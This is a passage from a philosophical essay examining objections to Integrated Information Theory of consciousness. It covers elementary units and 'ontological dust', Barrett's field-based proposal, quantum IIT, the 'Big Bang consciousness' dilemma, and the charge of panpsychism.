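The inference fails most clearly for elementary units, where the rule does not apply. Suppose the two cells that copy each other are elementary. Neither affects itself, so each has a φs of zero when they are apart. When connected, they form a system with a φs of 0.63. This is the simplest case of the engineering problem, and dust cannot solve it because the cells have no smaller parts.

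IIT can rule out such cases only if every elementary unit has a slightly unreliable influence on itself whenever it is not part of a larger complex. Tononi and Boly write that, to exist intrinsically, an elementary unit must have two possible states and make one of them more likely without making it certain. But they do not show that the units of our world meet this condition. Physicists have not established that elementary particles behave like noisy memory cells, or that they change in discrete steps.

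A defender could accept that some elementary units exist only as parts of pairs or larger groups. The dust would then contain no monads, which would avoid the Plurality objection. But if such a group could ever form from separate units, a conscious being would again arise from things that did not exist for themselves.

### Fields and quantum systems

The problem with monads comes from assuming that the world is made of indivisible units, so one solution is to drop that assumption. In *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics*, Barrett (2014) proposes that consciousness arises from information intrinsic to fundamental fields. A field has a value at every point in space, and particles are ripples that travel through it. The critics themselves call it an "intriguing possibility" that monads are such ripples rather than partless particles.

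Barrett illustrates the difference with a photodiode. An early version of IIT gave it one bit of information because it is either on or off, but electrons in its wire constantly fluctuate among many other states. The observer chooses which description to use, whereas a measure based on the field itself would not depend on that choice.

Barrett thinks the electromagnetic field is the only fundamental field likely to support a complex consciousness. The strong and weak forces hardly reach beyond the nucleus of an atom, and gravity only attracts, so it cannot form intricate structures by itself. The electromagnetic field both attracts and repels, and it acts over large distances. Neurons would hold a complex electromagnetic field in place.

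A circuit could also be scaffolding for a field. The simple answer to the engineering problem would then be that the engineer reshapes an existing field. Any patch of a field contains smaller patches, so it could always be divided into parts for the integration test.

But this answer works only if the field exists whether or not it is conscious. Barrett can assume that because he treats consciousness as a property of matter, like mass or charge, but someone who thinks that only conscious things truly exist cannot. Barrett also has no formula for the information in a field. He speculates that one might be based on thermodynamic entropy, but until someone finds a formula, nobody can say whether three gates would produce a conscious patch.

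Quantum versions of IIT keep the discrete units. In their *Reply to Rourk*, Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023) say they developed theirs to compare a fine-grained quantum description of a mechanism with a coarser classical one. They think consciousness seems to be a macroscopic phenomenon, and do not claim that it relies on quantum processes. Their version applies to quantum systems with a finite number of dimensions, and their examples include small quantum gates. It could in principle help to show whether the particles in a component score higher than the component itself, but it would not explain how an indivisible unit can be integrated.

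### Big Bang consciousness

The engineering problem also arises for evolution. Conscious animals presumably descend from organisms that were not conscious. If unconscious things do not truly exist, it is unclear what the first conscious animal descended from. Cea, Negro and Signorelli pursue this question in *Big bang consciousness* (2024), and Cea and Signorelli later state the result as a dilemma: consciousness either came from nothing or has existed since the beginning of the universe.

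Cea, Negro and Signorelli consider several ways to escape the dilemma. If consciousness began with life, the same question arises about the lifeless chemicals that living things came from. If the unconscious ancestors instead consisted of ontological dust, their atoms were still far older than life, and tracing the dust back through chemistry and cosmology leads to minimally conscious elementary particles that formed soon after the Big Bang. The paper also rejects a "formless stuff hypothesis", which might have avoided both sides of the dilemma.

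Tononi and Boly come close to accepting the older date when they suggest that, before large brains evolved, little existed intrinsically except ontological dust. Barrett had already argued that the potential for consciousness probably dates from the origin of the universe. Because the fundamental fields were symmetrical then, he finds it simpler to suppose that they all had this potential from the start than that it appeared as the universe cooled.

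An early origin of consciousness is strange, but it doesn't contradict what biologists know about animals. Evolution could still explain how rich experiences arose, with perception, pain and memory, even if something far simpler had always existed. The critics reply that there are strong reasons to link consciousness with life, which count against conscious particles. But those reasons come from animal consciousness, so they are weaker evidence about an experience with one distinction and no recognisable content.

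The stronger objection is that there is no independent evidence for conscious particles. Tests on human brains cannot detect them. The main reason to believe in them is that IIT implies they exist, and the theory requires them to have existed before the first brain.

### The charge of panpsychism

If every piece of matter belongs to something conscious, IIT looks like a form of panpsychism. The philosopher John Searle objected in 2013 that the theory would spread consciousness across the universe like a thin layer of jam. Koch and Tononi replied that only local maxima of integrated information are conscious. As Barrett quotes them, there is "my consciousness, your consciousness, but nothing in between".

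Exclusion answers the charge that IIT makes everything conscious, since under IIT tables and crowds are not. Many panpsychists also struggle to explain how billions of tiny experiences could add up to one large one. Exclusion avoids this problem because the tiny experiences stop when the large one starts.

The reply still leaves a dust of tiny conscious entities between people, and some of IIT's supporters accept this. Koch, in *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, allows that experience exists "perhaps even in brute matter itself". Barrett accepts "germs" of consciousness throughout the universe, and argues that a theory should be judged by how well it accounts for human consciousness. By contrast, Blanco (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory and Panpsychism*, thinks IIT has to clarify its axioms to escape the charge of panpsychism.

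Barrett and colleagues also find the dust unproblematic. They point out that the usual materialist view, in which experience arises from matter that has none, has no accepted explanation either. For people who dislike calling the dust "conscious", they suggest "proto-conscious", keeping "conscious" for structures that bear at least a minimal comparison with a waking human mind. This might also ease worries about having to give specks of matter moral consideration. Tononi and Boly similarly concede that the small complexes outside a person's main one "would not be conscious in any meaningful way".

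Calling the grains of dust "proto-conscious" makes the dust reply to the engineering problem weaker. The reply works only if the grains truly exist, which, under the principle of true existence, requires them to be conscious. If "proto-conscious" means that a grain has a very faint experience, the engineer has real materials, and IIT is a form of panpsychism. If it means that the grain has no experience, the grain does not truly exist. Barrett saw part of this difficulty in 2014. He considered calling the simplest cases "potential consciousness", but noted that they would still have some experience, and thought it more elegant to call all of them conscious.
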